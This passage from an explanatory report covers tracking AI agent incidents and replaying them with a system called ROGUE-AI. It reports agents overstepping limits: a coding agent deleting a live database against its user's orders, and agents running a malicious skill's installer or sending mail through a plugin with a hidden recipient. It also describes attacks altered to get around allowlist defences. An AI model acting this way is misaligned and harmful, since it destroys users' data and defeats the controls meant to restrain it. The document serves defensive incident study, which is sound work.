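Two searches are less dependent when they use different methods. One team could look for exact hashes while the other tests the behavior of suspicious models. A tracker could also plant harmless test files, disguised the way uploaders disguise real copies, and count how many each search finds. These methods don't cover copies that no public search could reach, so "50 public copies" is a safer claim than "50 copies".

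### Replaying an incident

Finding a surviving copy does not show whether it would still cause harm if someone used it today. Wang and colleagues test this with ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline with invented data. They collected 253 reports, corrected the records for 76 of them after checking better sources, and built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

Almost every replication has a control that leaves out only the suspected cause. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its user had forbidden changes. The reported cause was the agent's use of the live database for development work. In the replication, running the software's tests wipes the live database, while in the control the same tests use a temporary one. The models destroyed the live records in about half of the replication sessions and none of the 15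 control sessions.

Across all the replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, but in only 0% to 1% of control sessions. The controls matter because an agent might have done the same damage without the suspected cause.

The 13 replications with malicious or altered components most closely resemble the cases of shared skills and plugins. The models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions in these replications. An agent using GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three attempts. It also sent email in all three attempts through a plugin that, like postmark-mcp, added a hidden recipient. The email result mostly tests the plugin, since every message sent through it counts as harm.

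A tracker could rerun the replications whenever a developer releases a model and reopen a case if the harm returns. Running the whole set costs between $0.54 and $47 per model. Wang and colleagues tried this with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and got usable results on 63 replications. The newer model caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the earlier models, and avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made. That would justify closing those five cases only for agents that use the newer model.

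Failing to reproduce a harm is weaker evidence than reproducing it. In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five models reproduced the harm at first. Each model had three attempts, and 15 harmless sessions are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. Later attempts reproduced 39 of the 51 by using older or weaker models, allowing more steps, or correcting the test, often with product details that the incident report had left out. An incident record should therefore include the model's version, its standing instructions and what it had read before the harmful step.

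The result also depends on who builds the test. When another AI system rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred. A fix may work only against the exact attack tested. With defences such as lists of permitted actions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in five of 144 sessions. When the researchers altered the attacks to get around these defences, it caused harm in 30 of 69. Anyone who uses a replay to close a case should also try altered versions of the attack.

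### Objections to long-term tracking

A public list of surviving copies could help people who want the copies find them. For malicious software, the benefits of publishing details usually outweigh this risk, because defenders need the hashes and server addresses to protect their machines. For abuse images or AI models made to depict real women, every published address could lead to more harm. A tracker could publish how many copies it knows of and how many hosts have responded, and give the addresses only to the hosts. LAION faced the same problem when it removed illegal links from its dataset, and it hid them among millions of others. Outsiders can't verify a secret list, so an independent auditor should check a sample of it, as the FDA does when it contacts recipients of a recalled device.

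Automatic matching could also suppress lawful research. ROGUE-AI's public test set includes rebuilt attacks that a poorly designed matching program might delete, and an article that warns about a malicious skill may quote its instructions. A person should therefore review each match, except where the file is an exact copy of something illegal to possess. Publishers usually label a discredited paper and leave it readable, which is a useful precedent. Zenity Labs also listed the legitimate projects the attacker imitated, so that defenders would not block them by mistake.

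Companies may hesitate to explain a withdrawal because the explanation could be used against them in court. Luccioni and colleagues accept that a dataset's creators may have to leave out some legal reasons for withdrawing it. A company can still publish the file's status and tell people to stop using it without admitting fault.

Money is a harder problem. A tracker that checks each case after one week and then doubles the interval each time would check in weeks 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127. At an hour per check, the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry would need about 2,400 hours in the first year, somewhat more than one full-time job. A thorough search for copies could take much longer than an hour. The FDA's experience suggests that even an agency with legal powers drops follow-up first when it is short of staff.

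Grading cases by severity would reduce the work. About 9% of device recalls belong to the most serious class. If a similar share of the registry's records got the full schedule, the first year would take about 220 hours. Manufacturers pay for their own recalls, so companies that profit from hosting files could pay for checks on their own services. Volunteer-run registries and searches across several hosts would need public money or contributions from the companies that depend on them.

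Some cases may never meet a strict condition for closing, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. The FDA's standard of "all reasonable efforts" avoids this problem, but it is so vague that a host could use it to justify closing a case on the first day. A tracker can prevent that by setting the required searches in advance and using specific labels, such as "closed: no public copies found in two searches" or "closed: host refused to act". For the skills.sh campaign, an owner could stop scheduled checks after two clean searches, as long as the page still listed the number of infected machines as unknown.
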